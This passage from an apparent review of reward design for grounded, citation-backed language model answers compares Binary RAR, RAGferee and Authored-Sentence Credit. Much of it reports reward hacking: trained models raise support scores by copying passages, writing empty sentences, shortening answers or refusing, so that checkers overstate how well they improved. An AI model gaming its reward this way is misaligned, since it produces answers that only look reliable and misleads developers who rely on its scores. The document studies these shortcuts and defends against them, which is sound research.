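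The prompts had a clearer effect. Asking for citations raised the later models' estimated fabrication rate from 34.2% to 73.7%, while the pretrained models' rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%. Longer answers explain only part of the increase, because fabrication was 28 percentage points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked for a long answer. The difference was 13 points under the original scoring procedure, which accepted some fabricated citations as real. Telling models to admit uncertainty lowered fabrication in all three groups, largely because they gave fewer citations, so an inability to avoid fabricating can't be the whole explanation.

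Testing fewer models than planned also weakened the study's main test. The planned 23 models would have given it 97.5% power, but twelve gave it only 73%. When Naboulsi noticed this, he or she committed to adding three specific models from the original plan, whatever the results. That raised power to 83%, and the prediction failed again. With the extra models, the citation request still raised fabrication in the later models by about 40 points. But the one added pretrained model also fabricated more when asked for citations, going from 47.8% to 71.7%.

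Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause. Later training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that complies with a request for two citations will invent them if it can't produce real ones. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the reward during training.

An experimenter could give the quality-only and grounding-trained models the same passages, include questions that those passages can't answer, and repeat Naboulsi's prompts. Being better at finding evidence wouldn't help a model give a supported answer to those questions. If the grounding-trained model still made fewer unsupported claims on them when asked for citations, the reward would have changed how it responds when it has no source.

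## Separating support from general answer quality

Raters choosing the better of two answers consider fluency, completeness, length and visible citations as well as whether the retrieved passages support the claims. A reward model trained on their choices learns to reward all of these qualities, so a model trained against it can score higher by improving on any of them. A higher score or win rate therefore doesn't show that unsupported claims became rarer.

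Suppose one answer reads, "Domestic goats descend from the bezoar ibex of western Asia (passage 1)." A second answer says the same and adds that herders first tamed goats about 10,000 years ago, citing passage 1 again. The second answer is fuller and looks better sourced, so a rater who doesn't open passage 1 has good reason to prefer it, even if the passage doesn't mention the date.

### What readers reward

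For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) sent 1,450 queries to each of four commercial systems. Annotators rated each answer's usefulness on a five-point scale before checking its citations.

| System | Perceived usefulness | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences fully supported by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
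| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

The correlation between usefulness and citation accuracy was −0.96, but it was based on only four early-2023 systems, whose usefulness ratings differed by less than 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues suspected that copying from sources explained the negative correlation, because Bing Chat stayed closest to its sources' wording, even when the text was off topic. YouChat's results are more informative than the correlation because annotators found its answers the most useful even though its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine.

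In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people comparing pairs of answers from AI search systems. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model that included features of the answers, and found that longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209) were more likely to win. For roughly 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting ones had no significant effect.

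If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit lead in supporting citations (on the study's normalised scale) gives an answer about a 57% chance of winning the vote. A one-unit lead in irrelevant citations gives almost the same chance. A reward model fitted to these votes would therefore give nearly as much reward for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one.

These results are correlational, and answers with more citations may also differ in ways the model does not account for. Two experiments support a causal interpretation. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 4,927 US adults to different presentations of search answers. Adding reference links raised trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that even randomly chosen citations raised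 trust. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations, although people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

Both experiments measured trust in an answer rather than choices between two answers. Still, they suggest that raters should check each claim's support before they vote, as WebGPT's raters did.

Automatic rewards for answer quality can also reduce support. In *GRACE*, a benchmark that scores reasoning one step at a time, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only to match reference answers got better at matching them. But its score for reasoning faithfully from the context fell from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both the answers and the reasoning.

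### Testing a reward before training on it

A developer can find out what a reward pays for before spending any compute on training. The most informative test uses pairs in which the supported answer is plainer or shorter than the unsupported one. One way to build them is to write four versions of each answer, varying support and polish separately. These reward scores are hypothetical:

| | Plain and short | Polished and detailed |
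|---|---|---|
| **Fully supported** | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| **One unsupported claim** | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Here support is worth 0.6 points and polish 1.2. When two answers differ only in support, this reward always scores the supported one higher, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy test. But it scores a polished unsupported answer 0.6 points above a plain supported one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap predicts that raters would choose the unsupported answer about 65% of the time. The developer should report accuracy on these conflicting pairs separately, because an average over all pairs can hide the problem.

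The developer can also edit the passages and leave the answers unchanged. For example, adding the date of goat domestication to passage 1 makes the longer goat answer fully supported, so its score should rise relative to the shorter one's. Better style can't explain the rise, because only the passage has changed.

A cruder check is to delete the passages. If the right choice in each pair depends on the passages, accuracy should fall to about 50%. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

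### Reward models built for retrieved passages

*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,485 pairs of answers for testing reward models. The questions came from 18 datasets, the passages from six retrieval methods and the answers from 24 language models. Besides general helpfulness and harmlessness, the pairs cover reasoning across documents, sentence-level citations, declining to answer when the passages lack the information, and handling conflicting passages.

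Four commercial models scored the answers. Jin and colleagues dropped prompts on which the models disagreed, averaged the remaining scores and kept pairs whose answers were one to two points apart. The result had a correlation of 0.84 with human judgments on a sample. But even the citation pairs mix support with other qualities, because the models scored clarity and accuracy as well as three aspects of citation.

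On Jin and colleagues' benchmark, the best of 45 reward models chose the preferred answer in 78.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 85.9% on general helpfulness but only 68.1% on citations. Jin and colleagues also used seven reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each question. Models that scored higher on the benchmark's reasoning pairs tended to pick answers that contained more of the reference answer, with an average correlation of 0.80. This shows a link with correctness, not with support.

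Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, ran the deletion check on RAG-RewardBench. Without any passages, four general-purpose reward models lost only three to five points, and the best of them fell from 74.1% to 70.0%. Most of its correct choices must have rested on something other than the passages, such as style or the model's own knowledge, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a reward model checks the passages.

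Coman and colleagues have a reason to find fault with the benchmark, because their own RAGferee reward models did worse on it with passages than without them. But the general-purpose models' scores without passages are a problem for the benchmark regardless of how RAGferee performs.

Coman and colleagues built RAGferee's training set from MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions. Several open models answered each selected question, and DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each answer addressed the question and agreed with the retrieved text. The preferred answer had to meet both criteria, while the rejected one failed at least one. When the retrieved text didn't contain the answer, the preferred response declined to answer. The training set had only 4,000 pairs, about a tenth of them for unanswerable questions.

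They tested the resulting reward models on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs. The table compares their best model (24 billion parameters) with the strongest general-purpose reward model tested, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model.

| What the pairs test | Skywork | RAGferee |
|---|---|---|
| Answering when the passages suffice | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Declining when they don't | 23.2% | 81.6% |
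| Support, question answering | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Support, summaries | 61.2% | 75.6% |
| Completeness, question answering | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| Conciseness, question answering | 43.5% | 76.5% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 49.6% | 57.0% |
| **Overall** | **59.7%** | **75.2%** |

Nearly three-quarters of the overall gain comes from two categories, declining to answer and conciseness in question answering. The gains on support are smaller, at 10 points for question answering and 14 for summaries. General-purpose reward models can strongly favor longer answers. InternLM2-7B, trained on 2.4 million pairs, scored the concise answer higher in only 16.1% of the conciseness pairs for question answering, far below chance.

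Accuracy fell to 56.9% when Coman and colleagues trained their 24-billion-parameter model without passages and stopped using the support label to choose the training pairs, so the drop reflects both changes. They did not compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgments or use the reward to train an answering model, so RAGferee is evidence of a better reward but not yet of fewer unsupported claims.

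*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* adds LegalRewardBench, a set of pairs for legal questions. It also uses 1,600 of ContextualJudgeBench's pairs for training and keeps 400 for testing. Its reward models' scores aren't comparable with those in the table because the models were trained on pairs from the same benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues trained answering models in RAG-Reward. Their prompts asked for answers to web questions, restaurant descriptions based on structured data, and summaries of BBC articles. Two models chosen at random from a pool of twelve responded to each prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini compared the two responses on each criterion separately, then gave an overall preference, with instructions to weight hallucination and comprehensiveness most heavily.

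A reward model trained on 35,000 of these pairs agreed with o3-mini on 84.3% of new pairs. The best existing reward model agreed on 75.9%, but it had not been trained on o3-mini's labels. Zhang and colleagues then had each answering model write 16 responses per prompt and fine-tuned it on the responses the new reward model scored highest. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained version of Mistral-7B to the original.

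| Judge | All three tasks | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model | 69.2% | 64.2% |
| o3-mini | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| Human annotators | 66.0% | 62.0% |

The human judgments are the most independent, and they favour the trained model overall. For question answering they cover only 50 prompts, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so that result alone could be due to chance. More importantly, all of these win rates mix hallucination with other criteria. o3-mini judges hallucination separately before giving its overall preference, so reporting its hallucination verdicts separately would have been more informative, though they still wouldn't measure the rate of unsupported claims.

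### Binary RAR

The most useful comparison between rewards for quality and rewards for factuality is Chen and colleagues' experiment with Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). The method uses retrieval only to compute the reward, while the model answers from memory. The experiment is therefore more informative about how to design and test rewards than about how well they work in retrieval-augmented answering.

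Chen and colleagues took factual requests from real chatbot conversations and saved up to ten relevant web pages for each. During training, the system picked eight passages from those pages for each response, and a larger Qwen3 model looked for contradictions. They compared three rewards:

- Binary RAR is the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, which fails a response for a single contradiction.
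- VeriScore splits the response into claims and pays the share that retrieved passages support.
- A quality judge rates the whole response from 0 to 10.

Different models from OpenAI then scored the trained models' long answers, which avoided using the reward's checker as the test. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect claims in long answers and the share of incorrect answers to short questions. These results are for Qwen3-8B:

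| Reward | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Long-form average | Short-form average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Quality judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 27.6% |

For long answers, the paper's introduction reports a fall from 76.2% to 45.8%, but this covers only biographies. The headline reduction of 39.3% is for the average over both long-form datasets, which fell from 61.9% to 37.5%.

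The 2025 abstract reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect short-form answers on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These figures are percentage-point drops, from 71.2% to 26.8% and from 50.0% to 28.3%, which are relative reductions of 62% and 43%. The abstract of the version published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, instead gives the relative reduction in the average rate, 54.4%. Much of the short-form improvement came from the model answering "I don't know".

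Ten further tests covered instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding. The base model averaged 61.6, compared with 62.2 after training with Binary RAR, 60.6 with the quality judge and 59.6 with VeriScore. The clearest difference was on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare responses to everyday instructions and adjusts the score for length.

| Reward | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B | Relative change | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B | Relative change |
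|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | – | 41.7 | – |
| VeriScore | 42.2 | −22.8% | 38.4 | −7.9% |
| Binary RAR | 53.9 | −1.4% | 43.0 | +3.1% |

On WildHallucinations, the two factuality rewards were practically tied for the 8B model, so an experiment that measured only hallucination there would have missed VeriScore's effect on answer quality. Chen and colleagues found that the VeriScore model tended to replace informative details with safe, general statements. The damage to answer quality was much smaller in the 4B model, so the −22.8% figure shouldn't be taken as the usual effect of rewarding each supported claim.

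Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to combining a binary score with a check of the whole response. The binary score alone doesn't fully explain it, because usefulness still suffered when they turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5.

In the ICML version, Chen and colleagues also show in theory that Binary RAR makes responses with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. The reason follows from the first section, where the best policy reweights the base model's responses by $e^{r/\beta}$. Every response that passes the check has its probability multiplied by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before normalisation, while responses that fail are multiplied by 1. If a share $p$ of the base model's responses pass, the share after ideal training is

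$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $p$ = 20% and $\beta$ = 0.5, the share of passing responses rises to about 65%. If one passing response was twice as likely as another before training, it is still twice as likely afterwards.

Training can still shorten responses. A response with more claims has more chances to contain an error, so the ones that pass are probably shorter on average, and training makes them more common. That fits the drop in claims per biography described earlier. The result also assumes that the checker's verdicts are correct and that training reaches the optimum, which real training only approximates.

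### Judging quality separately

To find out whether grounding training made answers less useful, a developer needs a quality score that doesn't increase because an answer looks well sourced. The claim-level scoring described earlier can measure support separately.

The developer should remove citation markers, links and phrases such as "according to passage 1" from both answers before comparing their quality. Miroyan and colleagues hid citations when they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in a general chat setting. Users preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, with 245 ties. Repeating the comparison with citations visible would show how much they sway the judge. If the trained model wins 60% of comparisons with citations and 50% without them, its advantage comes from the citations.

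Each pair should also go to the judge in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. There are two common ways to combine the verdicts. Jin and colleagues average them, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%. ContextualJudgeBench counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer both times, so the same judge scores 0% and random guessing scores 25%. Order doesn't matter for reward models that score each answer alone, so guessing scores 50% for them. OpenAI's o1 scored 55.3% under the two-order rule, which is further above chance than the Skywork reward model's 59.7%. When comparing two answering models, it is simplest to count a split verdict as a tie.

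A preference vote doesn't show whether an answer left out something important. Before seeing either model's output, the developer can list the facts a good answer needs, then later count how many each answer includes. For the goat question, the list might be that goats descend from the bezoar ibex, that the ibex lived in western Asia, and that goats were among the earliest domesticated animals. An answer with only the first two covers two-thirds of the list, however well it reads. The list should contain only facts the passages support. Otherwise, the model could score higher by adding details from memory.

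Finally, the developer should repeat the quality comparison on answer pairs of similar length, for example those whose lengths differ by less than 10%. The need for this check depends on the questions. In Search Arena, the coefficient for length was 0.156 on simple factual lookups, less than half its value across all questions.

### What adjusting for length can remove

Comparing answers within length bands keeps a judge's preference for long answers from deciding the result. But removing unsupported claims also shortens answers, so adjusting for length can remove part of the training's effect.

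Suppose the base model answers 100 questions, and each answer contains ten claims, two of them unsupported. After training, the model drops both unsupported claims from 60 of the answers and leaves the other 40 unchanged.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 800 | 800 |
| Unsupported claims | 200 | 80 |
| Unsupported-claim rate, all answers | 20% | 9.1% |
| Unsupported-claim rate, pairs of similar length | 20% | 20% |

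The 60 improved answers now contain 20% fewer claims, so a 10% limit on the difference within a pair excludes all of them. The remaining pairs are ones that training didn't change, so the comparison shows no improvement. Controlling for length in a regression can cause a similar error, because the improvement the model made by leaving claims out may be attributed to length.

The same restriction can weaken training. Chen and colleagues built their DPO pairs from responses that differed by less than 10% in length, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to write less. This also excluded pairs in which the better response was much shorter because it left out errors. Losing those pairs may be one reason why DPO reduced long-form hallucination much less than the two factuality rewards did, although they attribute the difference to the fixed training data.

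Adjustment can hide differences in quality too. When Miroyan and colleagues controlled for length, number of citations and types of source, the Search Arena models' scores moved closer together. They caution that factuality and coverage may be correlated with citation features. A longer answer may also win because it covers more of the question, in which case adjusting for length removes part of a real difference in quality.

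The unadjusted difference in the unsupported-claim rate should therefore remain the main result, with the length-matched difference reported next to it. If the two differ, the number of supported claims per question helps explain why. In the example, that number stays at eight, so the trained model left out only unsupported claims.

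## Ruling out copying, shortening and empty sentences

A checker's verdict on a sentence doesn't depend on how the model produced it, so a model can raise its support score without writing more reliably. It can copy text from the passages, leave out the sentences most likely to be wrong, or add sentences that say too little to be wrong. Pham and colleagues looked for these shortcuts in models rewarded for the share of supported sentences and found at least one almost every time.

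They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall inside runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. All other sentences count as "written". A written sentence is empty if the question alone supports it. For the goat question, "The domestic goat had ancestors" would pass any support check but give the reader no new information.

### How copying raises the score

Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied, so the copied share is $\rho = n_c/n$. Let $s_c$ be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts and $s_a$ the share of written ones. Written sentences contribute $(1-\rho)\,s_a$ to the support score $R$, and copied ones contribute $\rho\,s_c$. Adding the two and collecting the terms in $\rho$ gives

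$$R = s_a + (s_c - s_a)\,\rho$$

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than ones the model writes itself, the score rises linearly with the share of copied sentences, even when $s_a$ stays the same.

The human labels in RAGTruth give a sense of the size of this effect. Across 131,087 sentences, annotators had marked errors in 12.2% of the written ones and 1.9% of the copied ones. The unsupported share is then

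$$1 - R = 0.122 - 0.103\rho$$

The share of unsupported sentences is 9.1% when 30% of sentences are copied and 5.0% when 70% are copied. A developer could therefore report a 45% reduction in unsupported sentences even though the model's own writing was as unreliable as before.

Readers of the second model's answers would see fewer unsupported sentences, but the lower figure can't show that the model has learned to write from evidence. The calculation also assumes that the two error rates stay fixed as copying increases. If a model copies mainly where it would otherwise have made mistakes, the error rate of the sentences it still writes itself also falls, which makes it appear better at writing from evidence than it is.

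Automatic checkers show the same gap. In answers from four untrained base models, the reward's checker rejected written sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and dataset. Two other checkers also rejected written sentences more often in all but one case. Even without training, picking the highest-scoring of eight answers raised the share of copied text on every model and dataset that Pham and colleagues tried.

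The result also doesn't depend on the five-word rule. When they sorted written sentences by similarity to the nearest passage sentence, the reward's checker accepted 91.4% of the closest third and 74.8% of the most distant third. The difference may partly reflect real errors, since a loose paraphrase leaves more room for them, and partly the reliance on shared wording that Godbole and Jia found in checkers.

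### What training on the score did

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways to raise this score. The table gives results on ASQA, where exact match is the share of reference short answers that appear in the model's answer. All figures except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
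| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

Judged by the reward alone, plain GRPO nearly eliminated unsupported sentences, but it did so because the model almost stopped writing. After training, 81.0% of its answers contained no written sentence, up from 15.4%, and the answers gave far fewer of the requested facts.

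Llama-3.1-8B reached an even higher reward, 99.8%, by writing short, empty sentences rather than copying. Its answers shrank to about eight words, its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released.", and its exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. Its copied share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, so an experimenter who monitored only copying would have recorded an improvement.

The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying at the base model's level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. With a $\beta$ of 0.04, the $e^{R/\beta}$ reweighting described earlier multiplies an answer's odds by about 12 relative to one that scores 0.1 lower, whether the extra support came from careful writing or from dropping a sentence. Pham and colleagues argue that a larger $\beta$ would shrink the benefit along with the shortcut, but they did not train with one.

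They penalized copying by subtracting a multiple of the copied share from the reward. They set the multiple to the gap $s_c - s_a$, which was 0.071 for this model, so that copying would get no more reward than writing. Copying fell, but the model declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. Refusals contain no copied text, so they incurred no penalty. The average reward reached 92.0%, which would have been impossible unless the checker had accepted most of the refusals as supported.

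DPO also increased copying by about fifteen percentage points, possibly because the preferred answer in each pair contained more copied text. To test this, Pham and colleagues repeated the training with pairs whose copied shares differed by at most two points. Copying still rose by about six points, and the answers still became about a fifth shorter.

Researchers had met similar trade-offs in summarisation. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) rewarded summaries of BBC articles when an entailment model judged that the article supported them. Human raters found 56.6% of the resulting summaries fully supported, against 27.3% before. The entailment model classified 94.7% as supported, which shows that the checker used for the reward can greatly overstate the result.

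The summaries also became about 18% shorter. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment verdict changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. The smallest model they trained, with 220 million parameters, ended up writing summaries half the length of the references. With the largest model, however, raters thought the trained summaries captured the important points 78.0% of the time, against 61.6% for the originals. A fall in length is therefore a reason to check what was dropped, but it doesn't prove that the summaries got worse.

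### Paying for sentences instead of answers

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it can reinforce a copied sentence because the rest of the answer is good, or penalise a well-supported one because of mistakes elsewhere. In samples from the base models, GRPO would have left the probability of many sentences unchanged. Among the rest, it would have raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences, 58.8% of the empty ones, and 75.5% of the supported, non-empty ones that the models wrote themselves. Because the rates for copied and well-grounded sentences are so close, training does little to discourage copying.

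Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which scores each sentence separately. The credit for sentence $y_s$ is the product of three tests:

$$r_s = \mathbf{1}[c(y_s) < \tau] \times \mathbf{1}[g(y_s, q) < \kappa] \times \phi\big(g(y_s, P)\big)$$

The first test gives zero to a copied sentence, where $c(y_s)$ is the share of its words inside verbatim runs. The second gives zero to an empty one, by running the checker $g$ with the question $q$ in place of the passages. The third measures support from the passages $P$. Both thresholds, $\tau$ and $\kappa$, are 0.5, and with that value the support credit is

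$$\phi(p) = \max(0,\; 1 + \log_2 p)$$

A sentence the checker rates as 60% likely to be supported gets a reward of 0.26, and one rated at 95% gets 0.93. A pass mark would give both the same reward.

ASC then compares each sentence's credit $r_s$ with the credits of all the sentences in all the sampled answers to the same question. If those credits have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the sentence's advantage is $(r_s - \mu)/\sigma$, apart from a small constant in the denominator. In this hypothetical example, the model writes two answers to the goat question and the checker assigns full confidence to every supported sentence.

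| Answer | Sentence | GRPO advantage | ASC credit | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (A sentence copied from passage 1) | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| A | "The domestic goat had ancestors." | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| A | "They were bezoar ibex." | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | "Today's goats come from the bezoar ibex." | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | "That ibex lived in western Asia." | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | "Herders first tamed it about 10,000 years ago." | −1 | 0 | −1 |

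The checker accepts all of answer A and two-thirds of answer B, so GRPO reinforces everything in A and discourages everything in B, including B's two useful sentences. ASC reinforces the three sentences in either answer that put evidence into the model's own words. A sentence that fails any test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if another sentence earns credit.

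### Results on four models and five datasets

Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 and two Llama models on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested them on those two datasets and on ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, which they had kept out of training. The unsupported shares in the table come from the held-out judge, Gemma-4-31B. The counts of supported sentences come from MiniCheck-Flan-T5, a held-out relative of the reward's checker. These are averages over the five datasets, before and after ASC:

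| Model | Written sentences unsupported | Supported written sentences per answer | Words copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28.1% → 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 29.8% → 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38.0% → 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40.3% → 24.5% |

The unsupported share fell in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 38%, and the fall was statistically significant in 14. The number of unsupported written sentences per answer, which can rise even when the share drops, fell in 16 combinations and rose significantly in none. When MiniCheck-Flan-T5 scored whole answers, including copied sentences, the unsupported share fell in 18 combinations. For Qwen3.5-9B on ExpertQA, it fell from 24.6% to 13.9%.

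The three comparison methods were GRPO with a KL penalty, the copy penalty, and a reward for each supported sentence without the tests for copying and emptiness. Their median reductions in the unsupported share were a little below ASC's, at 31% to 36%, and on both Llama models the sentence reward left a slightly smaller unsupported share than ASC did. But in 55 of their 60 results, the model copied more, wrote more empty sentences, refused more or wrote much less than the base model. None of ASC's results were flagged for any of these problems. The sentence reward increased copying in every combination, so comparing sentences with one another doesn't prevent copying unless copied sentences also lose their credit.

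The ablations on Qwen3.5-9B removed one part of ASC at a time. Without the copy test, the copied share rose to 33.3%, above the base model's level. Without the emptiness test, the unsupported share on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. With GRPO's whole-answer advantage restored, the model wrote more supported sentences per answer but made proportionally more errors on four of the five datasets.

Human annotators provided the most independent check. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they labelled one random written sentence from Llama-3.1-8B and one from its ASC-trained version, without knowing which was which. They judged 33.2% of the base model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the trained model's ($p = 0.01$). This is a relative drop of about 25%, smaller than the 38% measured with the automatic judge for the same model and dataset. The p-value implies a margin of roughly plus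 or minus six points on the 8.4-point difference, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller than the automatic judge's results.

Answer quality did not seem to suffer. With ties counted as half, ASC's win rates against the base model were 51.0% and 49.1% with two language-model judges, while none of the three comparison methods had a win rate above 50% with either judge. Human annotators chose ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the base model's in 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

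### Limits of the evidence

All four models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may respond differently. Results also vary between training runs, and each comparison method had only one run per model. In three runs of ASC on Qwen3.5-4B, between 6.5% and 8.6% of written sentences were unsupported on ExpertQA, compared with 8.7% for the base model. Differences of a point or two between methods therefore mean little, but the large differences in copying and refusals are harder to attribute to chance.

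The copy test only matches strings, so it counts a sentence that changes every fourth word of its source as written rather than copied. A model could learn to paraphrase that closely. ASC produced fewer near-copies than the base model in 17 of the 20 combinations, so this did not happen to any great extent here, though longer training might change that.

ASC also gives no reward for declining to answer, so its models refused less often than their base models, including on questions where refusing was right.

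The three tests also don't check whether a sentence is relevant to the question. When asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the ASC-trained Qwen3.5-4B ended its answer with a sentence about taking the prize as cash or in 30 annual payments, which has nothing to do with tax. The sentence passes all three tests because the passage supports it, the model wrote it in its own words, and the question alone doesn't imply it.

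In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for factual precision that ignored relevance raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the base model's. Adding a reward for detail further increased precision and the number of supported facts, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the extra facts were general and had little to do with the question. Combining the factuality reward with one for relevance kept almost all the precision and raised the win rate to 54.4%.

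### The case for copying

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same pattern in RAGTruth. Among the six models whose answers it contains, those that copied more hallucinated less. They suggest that copying leads a model to rely on its passages over its memory, and that a copied sentence serves as evidence for the answer because a reader can find it in the source. They therefore trained models to copy more.

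They generated six answers to each question, three of them with prompts designed to encourage copying. Automatic filters removed answers that scored poorly on support, copying, relevance or fluency, and a language model ranked the rest. They then trained the model by DPO on the resulting pairs, with high-copying answers preferred. The procedure needed only 365 questions with their passages.

On the part of FaithEval that contradicts common knowledge, the copy-trained Llama-3-8B followed the passage 92.8% of the time, 12.6 percentage points more than the best alternative method. The gains for two other models were 12.2 and 24.5 points. However, 241 of the 365 training questions came from the same part of FaithEval, so ConFiQA, a dataset of altered facts not used in training, is a better test. On its hardest questions, where every step of the reasoning depends on an altered fact, the copy-trained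 Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.5%, compared with 15.5% for a prompt designed to make the model follow its passages.

These models learned more than copying. Where a reference answer existed, Long and colleagues added it to the end of the preferred response and put wrong answers at the end of other high-copying responses. When they left this step out, accuracy often fell almost to the base model's level. Leaving out the high-copying answers also reduced accuracy. Training on a correct answer taken from an altered passage directly teaches a model to believe the passage, whether or not the response copies its wording.

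Accuracy on FaithEval and ConFiQA also depends only on the final answer. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the trained models follow their passages over their memory, but they don't show how many unsupported claims those models make when they write their own text.

Long and colleagues' results suggest where copying works. On biomedical questions where experts had found the evidence clear, the copy-trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.6% and the prompting method 76.8%. Where the experts had first disagreed, the copy-trained model scored 44.9% and the prompting method 46.4%, presumably because no single passage settled the question. Indiscriminate copying also failed. Another method, CoCoLex, took about 99% of its words from the passages in very long runs, but its responses contained the expected FaithEval answer only 17.9% of the time. Long and colleagues acknowledge that copying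 can reproduce a source's errors.

### When to quote and when to write

If readers mainly need a source's exact words, as with a legal clause or a drug dose, copying is the task. A developer can then guarantee the wording without any training. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a search system for computational linguistics papers that returns only verbatim text. The system can't invent a claim, but it can select the wrong text. On 100 query-passage pairs, their best model's selections had a word-level F1 of 53.6 against human selections (100 would be a perfect match). Such a system's support score is close to 100% whatever it selects, so it is more useful to measure whether the selected text answers the question. Someone also has to check that a quotation keeps its meaning out of context.

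Quotations are also quicker to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had 31 annotators rate answers ranging from lists of excerpts to free rewriting. Paraphrasing alone made each sentence take over 40% longer to verify, and the freest answers took up to three times as long as quoted ones.

The same annotators found the freer answers more useful, for reasons that depended on the question. When the question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave each director's nationality but never said "no". In medical answers, rewriting helped mostly by cutting long strings of quotations down to what the reader needed. Explanations meant for a child needed different words from the source. In all these cases a model has to write its own sentences, a skill it loses when training rewards copying.

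The experiments by Pham and colleagues are of this second kind, because the researchers prompted every model to answer in its own words. They accept that an ordinary support reward already suits products where quotation is preferred. A developer should decide which kind of answer the product needs before training, since the same rise in copying would be a success for one kind and a failure for the other.

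### What to report beside a support score

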